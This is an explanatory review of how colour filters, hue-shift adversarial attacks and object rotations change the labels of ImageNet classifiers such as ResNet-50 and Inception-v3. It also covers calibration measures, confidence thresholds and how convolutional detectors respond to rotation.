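Brightness curves can certainly change labels without any change of hue. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, measured how often some standard filters changed ResNet-50's label on 3,000 validation photographs, three from each class. One was gamma correction, which brightens or darkens a picture along a curve:

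$$v' = 255\left(\frac{v}{255}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 5$, a dark value of 64 becomes 193, and the whole picture looks washed out. This changed the label of 39% of the photographs. A logarithmic curve, which also lightens the dark areas, changed only 6%. Sharpening, which separates the fine detail from a smoothed copy of the picture and then adds that detail back five times over, changed 51%. It isn't a colour filter in the sense used here, because a pixel's new value depends on its neighbours. These percentages count every changed label, including changes from one wrong label to another, so they don't measure the loss of accuracy.

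Wu and colleagues' results can be compared with Maheshwari's results for rotation, because both studies used the ImageNet validation set and their ResNet-50 models have the same accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Change to the photographs | Top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Loss (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.1 | – |
| Tilt of 10° | 74.5 | 1.6 |
| "1977" preset | about 71 | about 5 |
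| Tilt of 25° | 69.4 | 6.7 |
| Average of 20 presets | 67.2 | 8.9 |
| Tilt of 45° | 60.9 | 15.2 |
| Gotham preset | 55.0 | 21.1 |
| Flip up-down | 51.6 | 24.5 |
| Quarter turn | 49.7 | 26.4 |
| Toaster preset | 47.1 | 29.0 |

A mild preset lowers accuracy about a fifth as much as flipping the picture over does, and a typical one lowers it a little more than a third as much. Of the three named presets in the table, only Toaster lowers accuracy more than the flip does.

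### Searching for a damaging hue

Hosseini and Poovendran look for a separate colour change for each picture instead of applying one filter to them all. Their program draws a random hue shift from anywhere on the colour wheel, applies it to the whole picture with the value channel unchanged, and runs the classifier. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, starting from the original picture each time, and stops if the label changes.

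The first try changes only the hue. From the second try on, the program also shifts the saturation by a random amount, and the limit on this shift grows by one thousandth with each try. Pictures that fool the classifier early therefore stay about as colourful as they were, and the greyest and most garish versions come last.

Hosseini and Poovendran tested the method on CIFAR10's small images, not on ImageNet. The method cut the accuracy of VGG16, a convolutional network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift made the network misclassify just over 14% of the images. As with rotation, even when a classifier tolerates most random settings, nearly every picture can have at least one that makes it fail.

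A hue shift can change how bright a pixel looks even when the value channel stays fixed, because value is only the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. For example, a hue shift of two thirds turns the orange pixel (240, 140, 20) into the violet (140, 20, 240). Both have a value of 240, but the usual greyscale formula gives 156 for the orange and 81 for the violet, so the violet is much darker. A hue shift can therefore alter the pattern of light and dark as well as the colours, which may cause some of the errors.

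*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) later ran the same hue search on ImageNet, using three validation photographs from each class. The search changed ResNet-50's label on 88.9% of them. The full search over 775 small rotations and shifts found a wrong label for 59% of the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The hue search had more freedom, since it could use the whole colour wheel while the rotations stayed within 30 degrees. The 88.9% figure also includes photographs that ResNet-50 had already mislabelled.

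Many of the new labels are close to the old ones. The 2020 filter study sorted the 1,000 classes into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothes, and counted how often the hue search changed a photograph's label to one in a different group. This happened for 41% of the photographs, so more than half of the changed labels stayed within their group. Some of those changes may be defensible, because colour can distinguish classes of similar animals.

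### Recolouring within natural limits

Shifting every hue at once turns faces green, grass purple and the sky red. ColorFool, the method the 2019 paper is named after, tries to avoid this by treating parts of the picture differently. A second neural network first divides the photograph into regions and marks those that show people, vegetation, water or sky, where an odd colour would be easiest to notice.

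ColorFool then converts the picture to Lab, a colour system with one channel for lightness and two for colour. The $a$ channel runs from green to red and the $b$ channel from blue to yellow. It never changes lightness, and it leaves people unchanged. Vegetation, water and sky may take any colour on the green side of $a$, with vegetation limited to the yellow side of $b$ and water and sky to the blue side. Everything else, such as walls, curtains and cars, may take any colour.

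Within these limits, ColorFool tries random colour shifts, starting with weak ones and making them stronger with each attempt until the classifier's label changes. It needs only the classifier's output. ColorFool is a recolouring method and not strictly a colour filter, because its rule differs from region to region.

ColorFool's restrictions barely reduced its success rate. It changed ResNet-50's label on 91.7% of the ImageNet photographs, slightly more than the unrestricted hue search, while a version without the natural colour ranges reached 94.8%.

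The evidence that ColorFool's pictures look natural is weaker. Shamsabadi and colleagues rated the pictures with NIMA, a neural network trained to predict how people rate the quality of photographs, instead of asking human viewers. ColorFool's pictures averaged 5.24, the original photographs 5.23 and the hue-shifted pictures 4.80. But the version without natural colour ranges also averaged 5.24, even though Shamsabadi and colleagues call its colours unrealistic, so the score is poor evidence that ColorFool's colours look right.

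### Choosing the wrong label in advance

So far any wrong label has counted as a success. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) tried the harder task of producing one particular wrong label. Their method, cAdv, uses a neural network that adds plausible colours to greyscale photographs. The network accepts hints, which are small spots of true colour at chosen places, and uses them to fill in the remaining colours.

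cAdv begins by throwing away the photograph's colours and keeping its lightness. It divides the picture into eight segments of similar original colour and checks how certain the colouring network is about each one. A road is almost always grey, while an umbrella could be anything. The program takes 50 hints from the segments with the least doubt, so that the road starts out grey. It then adjusts the hints and their positions in small steps, each time following the gradient towards the chosen wrong label. Unlike ColorFool, it needs full access to the classifier it attacks.

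The attack made ResNet-50 give the chosen label for more than 99% of the photographs. These came from ten quite different ImageNet classes, and the network had classified all of them correctly before the attack. When Bhattad and colleagues tried to reach a chosen label with the simple hue and saturation shift, they succeeded only 1.2% of the time. That shift has two adjustable numbers, which are enough to find some wrong label but rarely a particular one out of 999.

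Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original picture and a copy recoloured by cAdv for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. A score of 0.5 would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The recoloured pictures scored from 0.43 to 0.48, depending on how many segments supplied the hints, so viewers preferred the originals only slightly. They did not have to name the object, but since the shapes and lightness stay the same, it seems unlikely that many would have mistaken a car for a fish.

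### Golf carts and tench

A cruder version of cAdv suggests which colours the classifier associates with each class. It changes the colouring network itself and supplies no hints, so nothing keeps the colours realistic. The resulting images often took on colours common in photographs of the target class. For example, the whole picture turned greenish when the target was "golf cart", and the grey road in a photograph of a car turned blue when the target was "tench", a kind of fish.

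Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the green worked because golf-cart photographs usually contain a lot of grass, and that the blue made the classifier treat the picture as a tench in the sea. They present the second explanation as a hypothesis, and both rest on a handful of examples. One weakness of the tench explanation is that tench live in ponds and slow rivers, so photographs of them at sea must be rare.

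A better test would be to tint many unrelated photographs green, count how many the classifier then labels as golf carts, and repeat this with other colours. The study leaves such experiments to future work. It also proposes another cause, unrelated to grass or water. The recoloured pictures contain patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in lightness. The classifier has probably seen very few such patches, because in natural photographs a border between two colours is usually also a border between light and dark.

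### Filters that hide a pattern

The 2020 study of learnable filters uses an attack called FilterFool, which trains a small neural network for each photograph. The network is trained to make the photograph look as if an ordinary filter had been applied, while causing the classifier to give it a label from a different one of the 11 groups. Training stops when the picture meets both aims, or after 3,000 steps.

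This succeeded on almost every photograph. Shamsabadi and colleagues then showed 33 people the original photograph, the FilterFool version and the ordinary filter's version for seven seconds. In 83% of the answers, people saw no difference between the two filtered versions. This shows that FilterFool imitates the filter well, but not that either version looks natural.

Little of FilterFool's success is due to the filter itself. The ordinary logarithmic curve changed 6% of ResNet-50's labels, while FilterFool's imitation of it changed all of them. The other label changes must come from small differences that most viewers missed, which makes FilterFool similar to adversarial noise. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary photo filters affect a classifier.

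Pictures made to fool one network often fail to fool another, and how often they fail varies a good deal between methods. The table shows how often pictures made with ResNet-50 fooled that network and a second one that the program had never used. For comparison, it includes DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest pixel noise that fools a network.

| Method | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Success on a second network (%) |
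| --- | --- | --- |
| Hue and saturation search | 88.9 | 54.0 (ResNet-18) |
| ColorFool | 91.7 | 34.8 (ResNet-18) |
| cAdv, hints from four segments | 99.8 | 28.6 (DenseNet-121) |
| FilterFool, sharpening | 100 | 40.7 (ResNet-18) |
| FilterFool, logarithmic curve | 100 | 16.8 (ResNet-18) |
| DeepFool pixel noise | 98.3 | 7.1 (ResNet-18) |

All the rows except cAdv's come from the same 3,000 photographs. The simplest method is the best at fooling networks other than the one it targeted, perhaps because it changes the colours of the whole picture instead of exploiting the details of one network. The pictures fool weaker networks more often. The pictures ColorFool made to fool ResNet-50 changed AlexNet's label 59% of the time, but those it made to fool AlexNet changed ResNet-50's label 11% of the time.

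An attack on colour alone can also be nearly invisible. Aydin and colleagues kept each pixel's brightness and shifted only the colour information, by slightly different distances in different parts of the picture. This fooled Inception-v3 on 96% of the images. In a comparison using ten images, 77 people judged 78% of the pairs of original and recoloured images to be the same, compared with 87% of the pairs that were identical. Converting every picture to greyscale before classifying it should undo most of this attack, since the brightness is intact. But as Aydin and colleagues point out, the conversion also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Inception-v3 lost 13 points.

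## Which wrong labels do turned objects get, and how confident are they?

A familiar object in an unusual pose can get almost any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The classifier gives most of these wrong labels low confidence, but it gives some a confidence close to 1. The main evidence comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which tested Inception-v3 on pictures of rotated 3D computer models of objects.

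### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty are vehicles, and the other ten are things found near roads, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. A renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene as a flat picture, placed each object on a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet's photographs, so the background gave the network no clues about the object.

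Six numbers describe an object's pose. Three give its position (sideways, vertical and depth) and three give its angles of rotation. Yaw turns a car as if it were rounding a corner, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side.

To check that the drawings were realistic enough, Alcorn and colleagues first rendered each object upright in 36 views common in ImageNet, at three distances and twelve yaw angles. Inception-v3 labelled 83.2% of them correctly, more than the 77.45% it scores on ImageNet photographs. These pictures had a white background and different lighting, so they aren't an exact baseline for the later tests.

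In the main experiment, the program drew all six numbers at random and made a million pictures of each object at each of three light levels. Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of them correctly for the median object. The jeep scored lowest at 0.29%, the school bus 3.48%, and the umbrella highest at 49.88%. Changing the light moved the median object's accuracy by at most 2.29 points, which is large relative to 3.09% but much smaller than the fall from 83%.

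### Why 3.09% overstates the everyday problem

Few photographs look like these random pictures. Depth varied evenly over 28 units, while the common views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. If the units are the same, the object was farther away in at least 71% of the random pictures than in any common view. At 28 units an object is less than a third as wide in the picture as it is at 8. Very close objects could be partly cut off, because only the object's centre had to stay inside the frame. Inception-v3's correct answers were mostly for objects near the camera.

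People would probably also fail to recognise the objects in some of these pictures. Alcorn and colleagues describe naming an object from an arbitrary pose as an "ill-posed task", and they did not ask people to label the same random pictures.

They also mapped the network's answers for 15 four-wheeled vehicles at the centre of the frame and fairly close to the camera, varying only pitch and roll. They report that the network mislabelled all 15 vehicles in 83% of the sampled poses, so distance doesn't explain all the errors.

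Results for balls, which look much the same from every side, also suggest that random positions and distances alone need not ruin recognition. Three soccer balls put through the same random procedure had error rates of 4%, 4% and 5%. A volleyball and a ping-pong ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, but many of their wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. The soccer balls' black and white pattern may also have made them unusually easy to recognise when small.

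In a further test, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 poses per object that the network got right. They changed one of each pose's six numbers at a time, trying 100 random values for each number. The table gives medians.

| What changed | Share of new values with a wrong label (%) | Smallest change that gave a wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sideways position | 42 | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49 | 4.5 pixels |
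| Depth | 81 | 5.4% of the area the object covers |
| Yaw | 69 | 10.3° |
| Pitch | 83 | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81 | 9.2° |

A turn of 8 to 10 degrees can therefore be enough to make a correct answer wrong. This figure is the distance to the nearest failure in either direction, so other turns of the same size may leave the answer correct. The starting poses were also random, and many were probably close to failing already.

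### From school bus to punching bag

The opening figure of the conference version, *Strike With a Pose* (2019), shows a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck, all of which Inception-v3 labels correctly from the usual angle with at least 0.99 confidence. In other poses, it labels the school bus a garbage truck (0.99) or a punching bag (1.0), the motor scooter a parachute (1.0) or a bobsled (1.0), and the fire truck a school bus (0.98) or a fireboat (0.98). A few of the wrong labels are vehicles with a similar build, but a punching bag is unrelated to a bus.

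Over all 30 objects, the wrong labels covered 990 of the 1,000 classes. Errors with a confidence above 0.7 covered 797 classes, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels at that level. This variety is surprising because the program never altered an object's shape or surface. Alcorn and colleagues could often produce a particular wrong label by running a separate search for it. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials and following an estimated gradient succeeded in 92%, although they chose the targets from each object's 50 most frequent wrong labels.

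The labels aren't random either. Alcorn and colleagues listed the 50 most frequent labels for each object at each of three light levels. For the median object, 47% of the labels across the three lists appeared on all three, so some poses evidently lead to the same labels whether the scene is bright or dark. The poses that produced the label "safety pin" looked alike even across different objects, but for most labels the poses varied.

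The errors also occur in real photographs, and the same figure includes a school bus labelled "snowplow" with 0.92 confidence and a fire truck labelled "bobsled" with 0.79. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 got wrong, five for each object, and copied the poses with their 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network also mislabelled 98.3% of the copies. When it looked like a typical ImageNet picture, the network labelled about 45% of the copies correctly, so something other than the pose must have caused many of the errors on those photographs. An informal blog post, *What Inception Net Doesn't See*, also reports that an Inception network failed to recognise upside-down cars, but gives no counts.

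### Do other networks make the same mistakes?

For each object, Alcorn and colleagues chose 1,350 pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on them. For the median object, ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4% of these pictures and AlexNet mislabelled 99.9%.

These figures are less striking than they look, because networks mislabel nearly all random poses anyway. In another part of the study, which did not select pictures that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random pictures of the median object. Its transfer figure is barely higher. The study gives no such baseline for ResNet-50's 99.4%, but Inception-v3's error rate for the median object was about 97%.

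The wrong labels are better evidence of a shared cause. When ResNet-50 was wrong, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, far more than expected by chance with 999 wrong labels available. For AlexNet, the figure was 10.1%. All three networks were trained on the same photographs, so they may have learned similar links between shapes and labels. A search of those photographs supports the idea that they include few unusual poses. For a sample of mislabelled pictures, the most similar training photographs of the same class, as measured by AlexNet's internal responses, mostly showed the object from a different angle.

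YOLOv3, which finds and labels objects in a scene, was trained on a different dataset, MS COCO. On the 13 objects suitable for the comparison, it failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. It also failed on about 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and confidently, so the difference of about 57 points is a fairer measure of the problem the two networks share.

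### Right answers at 0.41, wrong ones at 0.21

Alcorn and colleagues took the median confidence for each object and then the median of those values, which was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for wrong ones. Most wrong answers therefore had low confidence, and the punching bag at 1.0 is an extreme case. Confidence in correct answers was also low compared with the average of 0.78 on the common views.

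Low confidence on errors sounds reassuring, but 0.21 is still too high if only 3% of such answers are right. That would be poor calibration. A classifier with prediction $\hat{y}$ and confidence $\hat{p}$ is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\hat{y} \text{ is correct} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7, exactly 70% should be correct. The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, estimate it by sorting $n$ answers into $m$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ according to confidence:

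$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i) \right|$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}(B_i)$ is the share of correct answers in bin $B_i$, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_i)$ is the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier labels 100 turned pictures as follows.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
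| Below 0.5 | 50 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Above 0.8 | 20 | 0.95 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.175. On average, the stated confidence is 17.5 percentage points away from the accuracy.

The ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. On the common views, Inception-v3 was slightly underconfident, with a gap of about 5 points. On random poses, it appears to have been overconfident by nearly 20 points, but this is a rough estimate from median figures, and median confidence can differ a good deal from the average.

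ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it is sensitive to small test sets. It also doesn't measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that is right half the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to find the errors. Many studies therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others).

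### Calibration on altered pictures

Studies of calibration on altered ImageNet pictures have mostly used blur, noise and similar distortions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ResNet-50 on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortions grew stronger.

They also tried several remedies. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ chosen on ordinary photographs. In the earlier upside-down teapot example, "helmet" led by 2.5 and had a confidence of 0.92. With $T = 2$, the lead shrinks to 1.25 and the confidence to 0.78, but the label stays wrong. Dropout runs the network many times, here 128, with random parts switched off each time, and averages the answers. An ensemble averages the answers of several separately trained networks, ten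 in this case. The table gives the ECE over the distorted versions.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helps least because the best temperature $T$ for ordinary photographs is too small for badly distorted ones. Ovadia and colleagues saw the same weakness when they rotated handwritten digits by increasing angles. Models that were well calibrated on upright digits were not always well calibrated on rotated ones.

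Newer networks are better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 models and found that vision transformers were among the best calibrated and lost calibration more slowly under distortion than most other families. Roschewitz and colleagues studied 420 models and eight tasks, and found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Methods that improved calibration on changed images often worsened it on ordinary ones.

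A large enough change in the images can still make calibration very poor. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.55 for uncorrected ImageNet models on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. The paper's correction method often reduces it to below 0.15.

No study seems to have published the expected calibration error for ImageNet photographs that were only rotated or tinted. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) measured calibration through a full circle of rotations, but on small CIFAR images. The nearest test to a colour filter is in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), which changed the brightness of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 50% either way. On the study's preferred measure, a vision transformer was better calibrated than a ResNet at every brightness,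 and brightness hardly affected either network. On a second measure, which network was better calibrated depended on the brightness. Changing brightness does not change hue, so neither result shows how a green tint would affect calibration.

### Would a confidence threshold catch the errors?

A system can withhold its answer when its confidence is below a chosen threshold. Minderer and colleagues give the example of passing low-confidence images to a doctor. In the table of 100 turned pictures above, a threshold of 0.8 withholds 58 of the 64 wrong answers, but also 22 of the 36 right ones. Of the 20 answers that remain, 6 are wrong. A threshold of 0.5 withholds only 10 right answers, but leaves 24 wrong ones.

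The real figures for random poses are much less favourable. At the median values that Alcorn and colleagues report, about 309 of 10,000 pictures of an object would be labelled correctly and 9,691 wrongly. A confidence threshold of 0.41 would reject half of the correct answers and keep about 155. At least half of the accepted answers would then be correct only if no more than 155 wrong answers, or 1.6% of them, also passed. The median confidence of the wrong answers is 0.21, which isn't enough to determine whether so few would pass. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would reject even more correct answers and still accept the "snowplow" label that a school bus received with 0.92 confidence.

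Upside-down photographs should be easier to screen, because about half of their labels stay correct, so there are far fewer errors for each right answer. How well a confidence threshold works on them depends on how much the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap, and lowering all the confidences doesn't reduce that overlap. With only two classes, temperature scaling keeps the confidences in the same order, so a suitably adjusted threshold accepts the same pictures as before. Ensembles and dropout can change the order. Ovadia and colleagues found that, on blurred ImageNet photographs, confident answers from these two methods were more accurate than those from an ordinary network.

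Another approach is to alter the picture slightly several times and see whether the label changes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, show two pictures with the same softmax confidence, one labelled correctly and one incorrectly. Under small changes, the scores stay fairly steady for the correctly labelled picture but fluctuate for the other. They trained a second classifier to detect errors from such patterns, including on ImageNet.

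Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, need only the label. If $p_A$ is the share of altered copies that keep the original label $A$, their estimate of confidence is

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function and $a$ is a number fitted on test images. With $a = 2$, agreement on 90% of the copies gives a confidence of 0.93, and agreement on half of them gives 0.50. On CIFAR-10, with 50 rotated copies per picture, a ResNet-50's correct answers received a higher confidence than its wrong ones in 87.5% of pairs. On ImageNet, even two queries per picture improved calibration. The comparison was with trusting every answer completely, however, so it doesn't show that rotated copies beat the softmax confidence where that is available.

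This kind of check also rejects correct answers. A rule that accepted a label only if it stayed the same at all 31 angles within 30 degrees would reject 41% of ResNet-50's correct answers on upright photographs.

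## Why do the network's internal responses change?

A trained network's weights are fixed, so a turned or tinted photograph can only get a new label if it produces different responses inside the network. In a convolutional network, these differences start in the first layer.

### From pixels to responses

A convolutional layer consists of small grids of weights, and each grid acts as a detector for one local pattern. The layer slides the detector over the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. For weights $w$ and image $x$, the response at position $p$ is

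$$r(p) = \sum_q w(q)\, x(p+q)$$

A rectifier then sets negative responses to zero. The next layer detects patterns among the remaining responses, so the network builds up from edges to curves and eventually to things like dog heads.

If the object moves ten pixels to the right, its responses move ten pixels to the right as well. This is an example of equivariance. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, define it as follows, for a transformation $g$ and internal responses $\phi$:

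$$\phi(gx) \approx M_g\, \phi(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

$M_g$ is a fixed rule for rearranging the responses, and it should be simple, for example linear. Invariance is the special case in which $M_g$ changes nothing. ResNet-50 averages each detector's responses over all positions before it computes the class scores. The average doesn't depend on where the object was, so the layers' equivariance to shifts makes the output at least approximately invariant to them. Convolution is not equivariant to rotations in the same way.

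### Turning the picture or turning the detectors

Write the picture turned by 180 degrees as $x'(p) = x(-p)$, with the origin at the centre. Its responses are

$$r'(p) = \sum_q w(q)\, x(-p-q) = \sum_q w(-q)\, x(-p+q)$$

The right-hand side is the response of a turned detector, $w(-q)$, to the original picture at the opposite position, $-p$. Turning the picture therefore has the same effect as turning the detector, except that the responses appear in reversed positions. Each later layer receives a turned map of responses, so the same argument applies to its detectors. The final averaging ignores positions, so the reversal does not affect its result.

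Giving ResNet-50 an upside-down photograph is thus equivalent to giving an upright one to a network whose detectors have been turned upside down. The match is exact if the layers keep every position, and close in practice, since real networks skip some positions. Nobody trained that second network, so it is perhaps surprising that it still labels about half the photographs correctly.

A one-dimensional example shows what happens to a single edge. The detector (−1, 1) responds when brightness rises from left to right.

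| Signal | Detector | Responses | After the rectifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Reversing the signal and reversing the detector give the same responses. If a layer has only the detector (−1, 1), the rectifier outputs 0 for the reversed edge. If the layer also has (1, −1), the turn only changes which detector responds, and the layer is equivariant. A later unit that adds the two outputs gets 1 either way, so it is invariant. Whether a real network keeps its answer when an image is turned therefore depends on which detectors it has learned and how its later layers combine them.

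### What a half turn keeps and what it reverses

A half turn keeps every colour. It also keeps the direction of every edge, because a horizontal line is still horizontal afterwards and a line tilted by 30 degrees is still tilted by 30 degrees. The amplitude spectrum stays the same too. This is a measure of how much of each stripe pattern, from broad to fine and in every direction, a picture contains. The Fourier transform $F(k)$ gives an amplitude and a phase for each stripe pattern $k$, and for the turned picture

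$$F'(k) = F(-k) = \overline{F(k)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |F'(k)| = |F(k)|$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. A classifier that used only the amplitudes would give a picture the same label upside down as upright.

Rotating an image by 180° reverses the polarity of each edge (which side is brighter). Light usually comes from above, so the shading on a ball or a car roof ends up on the wrong side. The order of the parts also reverses, so a car's wheels appear above its windows.

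A quarter turn also swaps horizontal and vertical edges, which a half turn does not. ResNet-101 scored the same at 90 degrees as at 180, so the swap doesn't seem to add much damage overall. It may still do harm that is offset because a quarter turn is less harmful in some other way. For instance, light from the side is more common in photographs than light from below.

### Colour filters act on the first layer

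A first-layer detector has a separate weight for each colour channel. Suppose that its weights at one position are (1, −0.5, −0.5), which favour red over green and blue. With channel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the pixel (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) gives

$$1 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

A colour filter that multiplies the channels by (0.5, 0.8, 1) changes the pixel from (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.32, 0.2), and the unit's response falls from 0.5 to 0.14. Multiplying the weights by the same factors instead changes them from (1, −0.5, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.4, −0.5), which gives the same response to the unfiltered pixel. If the unit subtracts a threshold of 0.2 before the rectifier, the filter reduces its output from 0.3 to zero.

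The same holds for any filter that multiplies every pixel by a matrix $M$, because

$$w \cdot (Mx) = (M^{\mathsf T} w) \cdot x$$

Some colour filters correspond to a single matrix, including a hue shift of exactly one third, which only cycles the values among the three colour channels. Other hue shifts and brightness curves don't correspond to a single matrix.

Rotating an image by 180 degrees has the same effect as rotating the detectors in every layer, while applying a colour matrix is like changing only the first layer's colour weights. If the matrix has an inverse, adjusting those weights to compensate would restore the original responses. Greyscale conversion has no inverse because it reduces each pixel's three colour values to one.

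### The detectors that networks learn

The most detailed evidence about learned detectors comes from InceptionV1, originally called GoogLeNet. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that its early layers contain families of units that detect the same pattern at different angles. One family has ten curve detectors, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied in *Curve Detectors* by showing the network ImageNet pictures and artificial curves.

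Each unit responds most strongly to curves at one orientation. As the curve turns away from that orientation, the unit's response fades and another unit's grows. Curves more than 45 degrees away push the unit's value furthest below zero, and the rectifier sets it to zero, as it did with the reversed edge. The most closely examined unit was active in only 11% of cases. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later identified more curve detectors, which fill gaps between some of the ten units' preferred orientations.

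At this stage, rotating the image mostly shifts activity from some units to others, so the network still has the information. The shift isn't perfectly smooth. Cammarata and colleagues found that tiny changes in a curve's orientation could change a unit's response dramatically, which may be part of why classifiers fail at scattered angles.

Some later units respond the same way at every angle. A small circle detector, for example, adds up curve detectors of all orientations. But most objects look different when rotated. Olah and colleagues found that in the middle layers, rotated copies of the same unit become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become common. The network has units for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, and it combines them into a unit that responds to both. An upside-down head would need a similar unit of its own. Since rotated copies are less prominent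 in these layers, they are a likely place for the evidence for "dog" to get lost.

InceptionV1 also has families of units for different hues. Some of these units, found as far as its seventh or eighth layer, detect a spot of one hue surrounded by the opposite hue. A tint or hue shift changes which of them respond. But curve detectors respond much the same whatever the colours, and some line detectors respond to a colour change of any hue across the line. A colour filter may therefore leave much of the network's information about shape intact, as long as the edges stay visible.

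One family of units, called colour-contrast units, responds to one hue on one side of a boundary and the opposite hue on the other. Turning the picture by 180 degrees has the same effect on them as shifting every hue halfway round the colour wheel, and doing both restores the original response.

These findings come from few networks. Olah and colleagues saw some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images, but Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, notes that research on how networks build invariance has produced limited results, mostly for InceptionV1. Finding the families by hand is also slow. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) proposes an automatic search that compares a layer's responses to 32 rotated and mirrored versions of each picture.

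*On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) averaged all the detectors in each layer of VGG-16 and Inception-V3 and measured how much the average changed under quarter turns, half turns and flips. The average was least symmetric in the first layer, and symmetry tended to increase with depth. This doesn't show that the individual detectors are symmetric, because asymmetric detectors can have a symmetric average. For example, (−1, 3) and (3, −1) average to (1, 1), which is the same in both directions.

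### How much of the information survives?

Lenc and Vedaldi measured equivariance directly in AlexNet. They flipped or rotated the photographs and inserted an extra layer at a chosen depth. This layer moves the responses back to their original positions and recombines them with learned weights, while the rest of AlexNet stays fixed. If a simple rule $M_g$ exists at that depth, the layer can learn it and the classifier should recover its usual accuracy of 57%. Without the layer, accuracy was 56% after a left-right flip and 25% after an up-down flip or a quarter turn.

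They also counted approximately invariant channels. A channel is the response map of one detector, and it is approximately invariant if replacing its response to the original picture with its response to the transformed one reduces accuracy only slightly. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Layer | Accuracy restored, up-down flip | Accuracy restored, quarter turn | Channels invariant to left-right flip | Channels invariant to up-down flip | Channels invariant to quarter turn |
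| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 56 | 54 | 55 | 44 |
| 2 | 54 | 54 | 51 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 54 | 53 | 62 | 34 | 31 |
| 4 | 52 | 51 | 89 | 32 | 26 |
| 5 | 49 | 47 | 99.6 | 18 | 22 |

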